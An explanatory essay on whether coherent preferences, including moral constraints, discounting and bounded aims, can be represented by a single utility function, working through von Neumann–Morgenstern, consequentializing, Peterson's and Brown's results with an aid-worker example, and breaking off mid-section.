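# Can every coherent set of preferences be written as one utility function? Moral rules, limits and discounts as tradeoffs

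## Preferences, utility functions and the claim to be tested

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns real numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. Economists use these functions to describe consumers and gamblers, and philosophers use them to ask what makes someone's preferences coherent. Some people's preferences seem to fit this method poorly. They refuse to lie whatever the consequences, care less about a famine the further away it is, or stop wanting more of a good thing past some point. A common reply is that such preferences, if coherent, already are a utility function, one that contains a particular tradeoff between keeping the rule and everything else.

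The reply combines mathematics and ethics, and readers can easily assume that the ethical claims are as certain as the mathematical ones. So the definitions matter more than usual.

### Outcomes, prospects and an aid worker

An agent prefers one option to another when she takes it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. The usual notation for "the agent finds B at least as preferable as A" is A ≼ B. If A ≼ B holds but B ≼ A does not, she strictly prefers B (A ≺ B). If both hold, she is indifferent between them (A ~ B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain a person's choices, while a view popular among economists identifies preferences with the choices themselves.

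An outcome, in a broader sense than the everyday one, is everything that would be the case if the agent performed a given act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tended to count only what an act causes, but philosophers now standardly count the act itself and the past as well. An act's outcome therefore includes whether the act breaks a promise made last year. When the agent can't be sure which outcome will follow, she faces a prospect, which is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability.

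Suppose an aid worker distributes medicine and prefers to help more people rather than fewer. She will not lie, even to the officials who hold up her deliveries, and she gives more weight to people near her than to people far away. Three numbers describe any outcome open to her: the number of people she helps, the number of lies she tells, and her distance in kilometres from the people she helps. For example, (40, 0, 5) means that she helps forty people five kilometres away without lying, while (60, 1, 5) means that she tells one lie at a checkpoint and helps sixty people at the same distance. If a bridge on the route she can take without lying may be down, that route is a prospect, such as a 90% chance of (40, 0, 5) and a 10% chance of (0, 0, 5).

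### What the numbers mean

The least demanding kind of utility function is ordinal. Its numbers represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 900 represent the same preferences. For a finite set of options, an ordinal function exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and her preferences are transitive, meaning that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.

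Even an ordinal function can contain an exchange rate, meaning how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another. Suppose this function ranks the aid worker's outcomes:

u = w × (people helped) − 30 × (lies told)

where the weight w is 1 for people within ten kilometres and ½ for people further off. Then (40, 0, 5) and (70, 1, 5) both get 40, so she is indifferent between them, and the exchange rate is thirty nearby people to one lie. For people 500 kilometres away it is sixty to one. Cubing every utility would change all the numbers and leave the ties where they were, which is why the rate between sure outcomes survives any relabelling that keeps the order.

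(On this function she turns down the lie that would let her reach sixty people in place of forty. She would tell it to reach seventy-one. Someone who means "I will not lie" literally has no such number, and the trouble over absolute rules starts there.)

Ordinal utilities are no use for choosing between prospects. Suppose four outcomes have ordinal utilities 0, 2, 4 and 5, and an agent must choose between a coin flip over the middle two and a coin flip over the best and worst. The average utilities are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first flip. An ordinal scale records only the order of the outcomes, so the 5 could just as well be a 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, which favours the second flip.

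Cardinal utility also records the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure it using gambles. We can assign utility 0 to helping nobody and utility 1 to helping a hundred nearby people. The utility of helping sixty is then the chance of helping the hundred, with nobody helped otherwise, that the aid worker finds exactly as attractive as helping sixty for sure. If that chance is 60%, helping sixty has utility 0.6, and each person counts equally when she takes risks. If she requires a 75% chance, helping sixty has utility 0.75, so the first sixty people count for more per head than the last forty.

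The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. If the end points were 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the outcome at 0.75 would be at 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ by a multiplication and an addition. The ratios between gaps are the same on every version of the scale, so if the step from A to B is twice the step from C to D on one version, it is twice as large on all of them.

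### The axioms and the theorem

The gamble method assumes that the agent judges prospects by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of their outcomes weighted by probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a justification for doing so that starts from preferences alone. In the table, pA + (1−p)C stands for the prospect that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and A, B and C can themselves be prospects.

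| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | A ≼ B or B ≼ A | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C | Her preferences do not run in circles. |
| Independence | For any C and 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≼ pB + (1−p)C | Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. |
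| Continuity | If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 with pA + (1−p)C ~ B | A small enough chance of something terrible can always be made up for. |

The aid worker would rather drive to the northern village than the southern one. Whichever way she drives, there is a one in five chance that headquarters will call her home before she arrives. Independence requires that this chance not alter her preference, because it is the same for both trips.

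Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, is the one people most readily reject on first hearing. Many say they would not accept even the smallest risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

The theorem runs as follows. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the prospects one can build from them. An agent's preferences over those prospects satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

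L ≼ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M), where EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

and o₁ to oₙ are the possible outcomes of L with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Any other function v that does the same job is just u with a different scale and zero point: v = au + b, with a positive.

The proof is the gamble method with its assumptions paid for. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order from worst to best. Give the worst 0 and the best 1. (If the agent is indifferent between all of them, any constant will do as her utility function.) For each outcome o, continuity supplies a probability at which she is indifferent between o and a gamble on the best outcome with the worst as the alternative. Call that probability u(o). Independence then allows a substitution: inside any prospect, replace each outcome with its matching gamble, and she is indifferent to the change. Once every outcome has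 gone, what remains is one big gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best is p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ), the expected utility. Of two such gambles she prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize. (The argument also assumes that she treats a gamble over gambles as equivalent to the simple gamble with the same final chances.)

To see what the theorem commits someone to, suppose the aid worker has the utility function above, now read as cardinal. One road takes her to fifty nearby people, with a one in ten chance that she will have to lie on the way. The other takes her to forty-six and involves no lie. She takes the first road because its expected utility is 50 − 0.1 × 30 = 47, compared with 46 for the second. A one in ten chance of lying lowers her expected utility by a tenth as much as a certain lie would, which is equivalent to reaching three fewer people.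 The same arithmetic applies to every risk of lying she takes.

The preferences come first, and the function is worked out from them. A theorist assigns a lie a utility of −30 because of what the aid worker would and would not give up to avoid one; the number is not her reason for avoiding lies. John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists, and lately philosophers, keep forgetting this. They define utility as the value of a function that represents preferences, then start using the word to mean a person's good. Broome quotes Kenneth Arrow's remark of 1951 that one could just as well use the square of von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of the square root of her utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is the convenient one for describing how she handles risk, but that alone gives it no ethical standing.

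If "coherent" means "satisfies the four axioms", the theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, and the remaining dispute is whether a person who breaks one of the axioms is making a mistake. The best-known argument that she is uses money pumps, series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off for certain. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity it offers only something that is "almost a money-pump argument". Completeness is also disputed, but a refusal to lie however many lives it would save looks most like a breach of continuity, the axiom that this defence supports least.

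### Three things people call "bounded"

The word "bounded" also causes confusion when applied to preferences, because it has at least three meanings. The first is a ceiling on utility, where more is always better but the total never rises above a fixed number. The second is a discount on distant outcomes, where each person far away counts for less than a person nearby. The third is a target, beyond which more makes no difference to the person pursuing it. Here is an example of each for the aid worker, supposing she tells no lies.

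| | Utility of helping n people | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | n / (n + 50) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Discount (all of them far away) | n / 2 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Target of fifty | n up to 50, then 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The rows are on different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. With the ceiling, she still prefers helping 5,000 people to helping 500, but she would risk very little to move from 500 to 5,000. With the target, she is indifferent between them. The discount alone imposes no limit, because enough people far away outweigh any number nearby. A function can also give every outcome a finite number, as the theorem requires, and still have no ceiling.

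### Rules, rankings and five separate claims

The refusal to lie raises the ethical part of the dispute. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and that this ranking is what makes the act permissible or impermissible. Its versions differ in how they rank outcomes. Classical utilitarians rank them by everyone's pleasure minus pain, and ethical egoists rank them by what is good for the agent. Non-consequentialists deny that the ranking of outcomes settles what one may do, usually with two sorts of case in mind.

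A constraint is a rule against a type of act that holds even when breaking it would prevent more acts of that type. If the aid worker may not tell one lie even to stop two colleagues from telling one each, she is under a constraint. The constraint is absolute if no amount of good could outweigh it. A permission allows someone to do less than the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing describes a person in moderate pain who owns two painkillers and needs both because of a built-up tolerance. Two strangers in the same pain need only one tablet each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but most people think the owner may keep them.

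To consequentialise a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked one gives the same verdicts as the theory. Outcomes include acts, so a rule against lying can be represented by making "she lies" part of the outcome and ranking it low. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be treated this way, but a ranking is much weaker than a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) roughly translates an absolute constraint against lying as the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply that function, because its utilities are real numbers and infinity is not one.

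The statement "Any coherent preferences are a utility function with a tradeoff" therefore contains at least five claims. Someone could accept the earlier ones and reject the later ones, so each needs to be tested in turn.

1. The preferences rank outcomes. Behind the aid worker's choices there is an order over outcomes, with her own acts included in them, and she picks the highest available.
2. Real numbers can carry the ranking. For finitely many outcomes this follows from completeness and transitivity. For infinitely many it needs a further argument.
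3. One finite exchange rate governs risky choices. There is some number of people who make up for a lie, and a one in ten chance of the lie weighs a tenth as much.
4. One function serves all agents, times and sets of options. The numbers that fit the aid worker today also fit her colleague, fit her tomorrow, and stay put when somebody adds a third road to the map.
5. The function tells us something about the preferences. If a theorist may redescribe outcomes freely enough to fit any behaviour whatever, the existence of a function is no news about the aid worker.

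## How a moral rule is turned into a term in a utility function

The first of the five claims is that the aid worker's choices follow a ranking of outcomes. That ranking can reflect her rule against lying only if the lie itself counts as part of the outcome, and philosophers have argued for counting it in two ways.

### The lie as part of the outcome

One argument broadens the idea of a causal consequence. Oldenquist argued in 1966 that a lie is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and that speaking is a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. Baumann, in *Going Algorithmic*, thinks this is closer to redefining "consequence" than to broadening it. He cites Atwell's objection that cheating in an exam may consist of writing answers on cards and then looking at them, but is not identical to either event or to the two in sequence.

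Dreier's alternative, which Baumann says most philosophers in this debate now prefer, does not rely on causation. If the aid worker lies, her act constitutes the fact that she has lied rather than causing it, so Dreier calls this a "constitutive consequence". His example is a woman practising her badminton serve. She may value the precision and fitness that practice brings, and also having badminton in her life, which the practice provides simply by taking place. Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, gives a moral case in which someone promises to return a library book but leaves for a holiday in the Caribbean instead. One result is a broken promise, even if nobody ever wants the book.

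This much seems hard to object to, because people care about what they have done as well as its effects, and a description of the world that left out the broken promise would be incomplete.

### The recipe

Once the lie is in the outcome, the rest is a matter of weighting it. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, proposed taking whatever features of an act a moral theory considers relevant and building them into the consequences. Portmore put the same recipe in terms of rankings: whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is permissible, treat as relevant to how its outcome ranks. For the aid worker, keeping everyone nearby so that distance plays no part, the result is

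U = (people helped) − k × (lies told)

where k is a positive number, set at 30 in the earlier example. Suppose she can reach n people honestly, or m people by telling one lie. She lies if m − k is greater than n, which is to say if the lie reaches more than k extra people. With k = 5 she lies to reach six more. With k = 1,000 she will leave 900 people without medicine before she tells an official something false.

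To find k, a theorist only needs to find the number of extra people at which the agent is indifferent between lying and refusing to lie. If she refuses to lie for 29 extra people, agrees for 31 and is indifferent at 30, then k is 30. If the formula has the right shape, knowing k is enough to predict her choice between any two sure outcomes, including ones nobody has asked her about.

Many moral theories have this structure already. Deontology is the family of theories that make duties and rules basic. Moderate deontologists, also called threshold deontologists, think that a rule against lying or killing holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but gives way once enough is at stake. A finite k represents the threshold, so such a theory fits into a utility function with no loss of verdicts in these cases. (The term must count only the aid worker's own lies. Otherwise she would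 tell one to stop two colleagues from telling one each. Her colleagues then need functions of their own.)

Why should the threshold be 30 and not 29? *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd 2018) reports Larry Alexander's objection that thresholds are ad hoc and arbitrary, added in desperation to save a theory from counterexamples. If Alexander is right, the moral theory had this flaw before anyone wrote it as a utility function. The function just makes the flaw easier to see, because it needs a specific number where the theory can be stated with the word "enough".

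A constant k is also a strong assumption, because it applies the same ratio at every scale. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, observes that someone might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if this would save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid dropping an atomic bomb that killed ten million people, even if it saved the entire human race of seven billion, since it would require saving ten billion. Wonnell concludes that no linear rule fits both judgements. Both fit if k × (killings) is replaced with a penalty that grows more slowly than the number of killings, so that the penalty for ten killings equals about 10,000 lives saved and the penalty for ten million equals less than seven billion. A better curve won't remove Wonnell's other concern, that our moral judgements may jump from one kind of case to another and that following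 a rule may not feel like reading a point off a graph. But that concern is about how the rule-follower thinks, and the function is only meant to match what she prefers.

*Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* (Spector, 2021) sorts the ways of settling conflicts between rights or principles into four structures. It calls only two of them, balance deontology and threshold deontology, scalar, meaning that they work by amounts. A finite k suits those two but can't represent an absolute ban on lying.

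### A ranking for any set of verdicts

The method described so far requires a guess about what the rule-follower cares about and a formula to represent it, but another method needs only the moral theory's verdicts on acts. Portmore calls it the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps. For any choice, the procedure ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. If the theory also treats some acts as morally better than others, the procedure ranks their outcomes in the same order and by the same degree.

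On one view, an act is right if it accords with God's will, and God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. This view can be turned into a ranking of outcomes that places any outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above any in which she breaks one. The resulting theory forbids the same acts, but it explains murder's wrongness by where its outcome ranks rather than by God's will.

Peterson gives numbers to the choice facing Brutus, who is deciding what to do about Caesar. "Supererogatory" means good beyond what duty requires.

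| Act | Moral status | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder Caesar | Forbidden | 0 |
| Force Caesar to resign without killing him | Permissible | 1 |
| Put Caesar in prison | Permissible | 1 |
| Kindly ask Caesar to resign | Supererogatory | 2 |
| Do nothing | Forbidden | 0 |

Asking kindly has the highest number in the table, so the rule "choose the highest-ranked outcome" requires Brutus to ask kindly and forbids prison, which the theory permits. Peterson therefore replaces the rule with satisficing consequentialism, on which a good enough outcome is permissible and the best one is supererogatory.

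Other consequentialists keep the rule and add a second ranking. Recall the man who needs both of his painkillers when two strangers need only one each. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory, Schefflerian utilitarianism, that ranks outcomes once by the good they do other people and once by everyone's good with the agent's own share multiplied by ten. An act is permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. If relieving one person's pain counts as 1, giving the tablets away scores 2 for others and keeping them scores 0. On the adjusted total, keeping them scores 10 and giving them away scores 2. Neither act loses twice, so he may do either. The encyclopedia admits that the multiplier of ten looks arbitrary. The method also uses two functions to represent one moral theory, which is awkward for anyone who said that one would always be enough. (The man's own preference is a different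 matter. He may prefer to keep the tablets, and a single function can represent that. It is the permission to go either way that takes two.)

The Footian Procedure can also fail. If a theory ranks act A as morally better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A, no transitive ranking can reproduce it. Theories on which every available act is wrong in some situations are also a problem. Apart from cases like these, the procedure succeeds because it copies the theory's verdicts.

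### Why an order is not enough

Some philosophers translate rules into rankings to work out what a moral theory requires of people who lack full information. Seth Lazar, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, does this for his non-consequentialist theory. He turns its verdicts about fully known cases into values for outcomes, then applies decision theory to those values to get verdicts about risky cases. The values must be numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, and the Footian Procedure produces such numbers only if the theory already specifies how much better one act is than another.

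Peterson argues against Portmore and Campbell Brown, who think an ordinal ranking is enough. Suppose Brutus can send a messenger who is equally likely to murder Caesar and to ask him politely to go. If asking politely has a utility of 2, sending the messenger has the same expected utility as prison. At 900 its expected utility is higher than prison's, and at 1.5 it is lower. All three numbers are consistent with the same moral verdicts about the five acts.

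The same problem arises with sequences, for example when comparing two permissible acts over two days with a supererogatory act followed by a forbidden one. If forbidden, permissible and supererogatory acts score 0, 1 and 2, the totals are equal, but other numbers in the same order can make either total larger. Rule consequentialism, in the version Peterson has in mind, judges an act by how well acts of its type turn out on average, and ranks cannot be meaningfully averaged.

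The same doubt applies to the aid worker's threshold. Her indifference at thirty people shows how she compares lying for sure with a sure gain, but not how she regards a one in ten chance of lying. She might consider that chance a tenth as bad as lying, or nearly as bad as lying, and both attitudes are consistent with k = 30 when she knows what will happen.

### Oddie and Milne's theorem

Moving from ranks to quantities requires further assumptions. In *Act and value*, Oddie and Milne (1991) add some in a theorem that Peterson reconstructs. They start with a moral theory that sorts acts into a finite number of ordered categories, such as forbidden and permissible. They count a theory as consequentialist if it assigns values to states of affairs, an act's moral status depends only on the act's value, and that value depends only on the values and probabilities of the act's possible outcomes.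 They then add three structural conditions, which together imply that an act's value is its expected utility, calculated with objective probabilities.

The theorem is that if the expected utility axioms hold for all outcomes, every moral theory M has a counterpart M* that is consequentialist in this sense and orders acts exactly as M does. This is much stronger than the Footian Procedure, because M* includes cardinal utilities and a rule for handling risk. However, Peterson argues that many non-consequentialists would deny that the axioms hold for all outcomes.

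Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. But somebody who must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's may think that neither violation is worse and that they aren't equally bad. If moral dilemmas are like this, measuring options on a scale of real numbers rules them out by assumption.

The other difficulty is continuity. Real numbers have the Archimedean property: however large one positive number is and however small another, enough copies of the small one will exceed the large one. On Peterson's reading, Robert Nozick, the defender of natural rights, would call an outcome that includes a rights violation infinitely worse than one that does not. Now take two fairly good acts, one slightly better than the other, and a murder. Continuity implies that some gamble, with a high chance of the better act and a tiny chance of the murder, is preferable to the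 other good act for certain. Peterson thinks that several non-consequentialist theories, including Nozick's, can't accept such a trade. (Nozick himself left it open how slight a risk of violating someone's rights would still violate them.)

So the theorem covers the aid worker who would lie for thirty-one people and who considers a one-in-ten chance of lying a tenth as bad as lying, but not a colleague who would refuse to lie for any number of people. Peterson doesn't think this defeats the project, because mathematicians can represent the colleague's preferences with lists of numbers instead of single numbers. But he would rather have one method for all moral theories.

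### Utilities from moral doubt

Peterson derives his numbers from uncertainty about the facts. In a thought experiment the facts are stipulated, so we can be certain what a moral theory implies. In real life, a man who believes that promises bind absolutely may be only 99% sure that he promised the librarian to return the book today. So for any set of available acts, we can ask how probable it is that a given act has the highest moral status in the set, according to the theory.

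To turn these probabilities into utilities, he borrows the choice axiom that Luce proposed in 1959. Suppose a diner faces a list of two red wines and two white. The axiom says that it makes no difference whether she first picks a colour and then a bottle, or picks among all four at once. If she is equally likely to go either way at each stage, any particular bottle has a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼. In general, where A is part of a larger set B,

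P(x is chosen from B) = P(x is chosen from A) × P(the choice from B falls in A)

Peterson reads "is chosen" as "is morally best". From this axiom and the laws of probability it follows that there is a function u, with positive values, such that for every set A of the available acts

P(f is best in A) = u(f) / (sum of u(g) for all g in A)

To prove this, let u be each act's probability in the full set. Under the axiom, when some acts are removed, the probabilities of the rest keep their proportions. Dividing each remaining act's u by the sum of the remaining values preserves those proportions, so it gives the new probabilities. Only the unit of u is arbitrary, so ratios between utilities are meaningful.

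Suppose an aid worker's rule forbids lying, and she can drive the honest road, make an evasive remark at the checkpoint, or turn back. She is not sure whether the remark would be a lie. She puts the chances that each act is best by her own rule at 80%, 15% and 5%, which gives utilities in the same ratio: 16, 3 and 1. If headquarters then forbids her to turn back, the chance that the honest road is best becomes 16/19, or about 84%.

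The construction requires every one of these probabilities to be above zero, which Peterson justifies by claiming that nobody is ever entirely certain about the moral status of a real act. It also assumes the choice axiom, which is harder to accept because it fails in quite ordinary cases. Suppose the aid worker can reach forty people honestly, reach thirty-nine honestly in an otherwise identical way, or reach sixty by making a remark that has an even chance of being a lie. The remark is worse than both honest options if it is a lie and better than both if it isn't. Each honest option therefore has a 50% chance of being better than the remark, so the theorem gives all three acts the same utility. This implies only a 50% chance that reaching forty people honestly is better than reaching thirty-nine, although the aid worker is practically certain that it is.

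Even where the axiom holds, the numbers measure her confidence that an act is wrong, not how wrong it is. Suppose she is 99% sure that a small lie about her age would be wrong, and 90% sure that it would be wrong to shoot at a shape in the dark. Keeping quiet about her age then gets 99 times the utility of lying, while holding her fire gets only nine times the utility of shooting, even though shooting is the more serious wrong. It is misleading to say, as Peterson does, that a probability close to one can represent the conviction that murder is infinitely worse than its alternative, because someone can be nearly certain that an act is only slightly wrong.

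These utilities also fail to serve the purpose for which Peterson wanted a cardinal scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies averaging utilities because it connects them to preferences between prospects. Luce's theorem doesn't make that connection. An even chance of the honest road or turning back has an average utility of 8.5, compared with 3 for the remark, but neither the aid worker's beliefs nor the axiom commits her to preferring the gamble. The construction yields a real-valued function on acts that gives the highest value to the act most likely to be right, but it is not a utility function in the sense that expected utility theory requires.

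### A function that fits any behaviour

Peterson had presented the result as part of an "asymmetry argument": consequentialists can account for duties, rights and virtues, but other theories can't account for the fundamental importance of consequences, so it is virtually impossible not to be a consequentialist. The user lukeprog quoted this argument on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*. A commenter, Carl, pointed out that a rule against lying now needs a new function at each new moment, and someone conceded in reply that this "substantially undermines the importance of Peterson's result". Another commenter called the result "as true as it is irrelevant", since one can represent any agent by assigning 1 to what it wants to do and 0 to what it doesn't.

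A stricter version of that function drops even the reference to wants. For each complete history h of the world up to a choice, and each act a that is possible at that point, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise

U assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and no more than 1 to anything else, so the agent maximises U. Grace (2021), discussing an argument by Rohin Shah about whether advanced AI must pursue goals, applies this to a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises a function that rewards the right twitch in each detailed situation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe, living or not, perfectly maximises a function of this kind.

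The function fits the aid worker too, and would fit her equally well if she decided whether to lie by the day of the week. But it gives 0 to every act she turns down. If she helps sixty people when she could have helped fifty or none, helping fifty and helping none both get 0, although she would much rather help fifty. The function contains no exchange rate between lies and people, and nobody can write it down until she has acted. The formula with k = 30 needed one answer from her and then predicted what she would do at the next checkpoint, where she might have proved it wrong.

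## Rules that vary with the agent, the moment and the options available

The formula with k = 30 fits one aid worker on one day, with two roads to choose from. But her colleague may follow the same rule, she will reach more checkpoints tomorrow, and a third road may become available. For choices without risk, a theorem by Campbell Brown gives the exact conditions under which one ranking can cover all these cases.

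### Three conditions for a single ranking

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) treats outcomes in the broad sense as possible worlds, meaning complete ways that everything could be. An agent i brings about one world from a finite set A. Brown represents a moral theory by a function R, where Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds in A that i may permissibly choose. R maximises a ranking if, for every agent and every such set, the permissible worlds are exactly those that rank at least as high as everything else in the set. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if R maximises exactly one complete and transitive ranking, and proves that this holds if and only if R meets three conditions.

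| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent neutrality | Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) | Any two agents who face the same worlds may choose the same ones. |
| No moral dilemmas | Rᵢ(A) is never empty | There is always something the agent may do. |
| Dominance | If A and B both contain x and y, and x is in Rᵢ(A) but y is not, then y is not in Rᵢ(B) | If x is right and y wrong in one situation, y is wrong wherever x is available. |

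If a single ranking determines the verdicts, the conditions follow. The ranking is the same for every agent, and every finite set of options has a top-ranked option. If x is right and y is wrong, x ranks above y, so y can't be at the top of any set that contains x.

To prove the converse, we build the ranking out of the verdicts. Let y rank at least as high as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. One of the two is always permissible, so this ranks every pair. Suppose transitivity failed: y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank as high as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z alone, so by dominance it is also wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible in that three-way choice, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z alone, but z is permissible there. So y is wrong in the three-way choice too,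 and the same argument applied to x and y shows that x is wrong. The agent then has no permissible option, which contradicts the second condition.

The ranking must also give the correct verdicts for larger sets. Suppose a world x is right in a larger set. If x were wrong in a choice between x and another member y, then y would be right in that choice, and dominance would make x wrong in the larger set. So x ranks at least as high as every member. Now suppose x is wrong in the larger set. Then some other world in the set is right, and by dominance x is wrong in a choice between the two, so x is not at the top. By agent neutrality, the same ranking holds for everyone. It is the only ranking that works, because any two different rankings disagree about some pair, and the verdict on that pair fits only one of them.

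The theorem gives an ordering of worlds and doesn't cover risk, so it establishes less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. Its negative result is strong for the same reason. If a theory breaks any of the three conditions, no choice of weights will produce a single function that always gives the permissible acts the highest values.

Brown assumes that any agent can face any set of worlds, even worlds she could never choose, such as one in which she was never born. He concedes that without this assumption, the worlds open to one agent might never be open to another, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. Several attempts to preserve a single ranking rely on this possibility.

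### One lie to prevent two

Rules like the aid worker's violate agent neutrality. Nozick considered a "utilitarianism of rights", which counts violations of rights as bad outcomes and aims for as few as possible. He objected that rights are constraints, which forbid one violation even to prevent two. If the aid worker and a colleague are both under the rule, and exactly one of them will lie, each must choose the world in which the other lies.

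Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, uses a case of Mark Schroeder's to show that a single ranking would contradict itself here. Hans, Franz and Jens can each prevent the other two from killing by killing one person. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans kills, J&F the outcome in which only Jens and Franz kill, and so on, and let ">" mean "is better than". The argument assumes only that an extra killing makes an outcome worse.

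- Hans may not kill, so J&F > H. An extra killing makes things worse, so H > H&F. Therefore J&F > H&F.
- Jens may not kill, so H&F > J. An extra killing makes things worse, so J > J&F. Therefore H&F > J&F.

The usual repair, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed in the early 1980s, is to let the ranking depend on who is evaluating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs above the outcome in which he alone breaks his. For the aid workers, the repair gives each agent i a function of her own:

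Uᵢ = (people helped) − k × (lies told by i)

Agent-relative rules fit a ranking of pairs, each consisting of a world and a person, instead of worlds, and perhaps this still counts as one function. Brown uses such a ranking to represent the goal shared by two runners who both want to win a race, although different events would count as winning for each. But the ranking is never unique, because no one's choice depends on how one person's pairs compare with another's. When the aid worker chooses, she compares only pairs that have her as the person, and her colleague compares only pairs that have him. We could add 1,000 to the value of every pair that has him, which would change the combined ranking without changing what either of them does. Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are better understood as giving each of us a different thing to maximise.

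This result is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to show that all moral theories require us to promote one thing, the good. A commenter on *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* also worried that if each person is trying to minimise her own lies, we can no longer tell them all to maximise the good consequences. But the result does little to weaken the claim that the aid worker's preferences have a utility function, which is Uᵢ with i standing for her. Nothing settles how her numbers compare with her colleague's. That is no more troubling than the arbitrary zero point of her own scale.

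Kieran Setiya and Tom Dougherty have tried to do without relativity. As Portmore describes their approach in *Consequentializing Constraints*, everyone has the aim of minimising promises broken to prevent other broken promises, and this aim takes priority over minimising broken promises in general. If Abe breaks his promise so that Bert and Carl keep theirs, the outcome contains one breach of the graver kind. If he keeps it, Bert and Carl commit two ordinary breaches, which everyone can agree is better. The approach also removes the contradiction about Hans, because a killing he commits to prevent other killings is now worse than one he commits for some other reason, so "H" cannot stand for both.

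Portmore calls the proposal deeply implausible, because each of us ought to prefer, other things being equal, that somebody else break a promise. The proposal also fails when one breach of the graver kind would prevent more of that kind. Suppose Bert and Carl are each about to break a promise to prevent further breaches, and Abe can stop them both by breaking his. One graver breach would then replace two, so the shared ranking favours Abe breaking his promise and no longer supports the constraint.

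Howard keeps the value of outcomes neutral but makes the outcomes first-personal. He imagines that Lois Lane needs rescuing and has enough battery for one phone call. She values Superman's arrival at 10 and Clark Kent's at 1, unaware that they are the same man, and she thinks whichever one she calls has a 99% chance of arriving and the other a 1% chance. Calling Superman then has an expected value of 9.91 and calling Clark 1.09, although the same person would come. So a decision-maker can assign one event two values, depending on how she thinks of it. Howard proposes that a killing is worse when the agent thinks of it as "I kill". Only Hans can think of a killing by Hans that way. Jens's outcomes can include "Hans kills" but never Hans's "I kill", so Hans and Jens are no longer reasoning about the same outcomes.

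This gives a single ranking, and Howard is right that it is consistent. But it avoids the contradiction only because no two agents share the outcomes that matter, which is the gap Brown left open. The outcomes now depend on the agent, instead of the values. Howard's version probably better describes how someone under a constraint thinks, because what troubles Hans is that he himself would be the killer.

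### One lie today to prevent two tomorrow

Even for one person, we have to decide which of her lies the function counts. Suppose it counts every lie she tells, at any time. The aid worker knows that she will give in to pressure and lie at two checkpoints tomorrow, unless she lies to an official today to get a pass that exempts her from both. Lying today subtracts k from her utility and not lying subtracts 2k, so lying today ranks higher. Someone who thinks of her rule as a constraint will find this odd, because the aid worker would not tell one lie to prevent two by other people.

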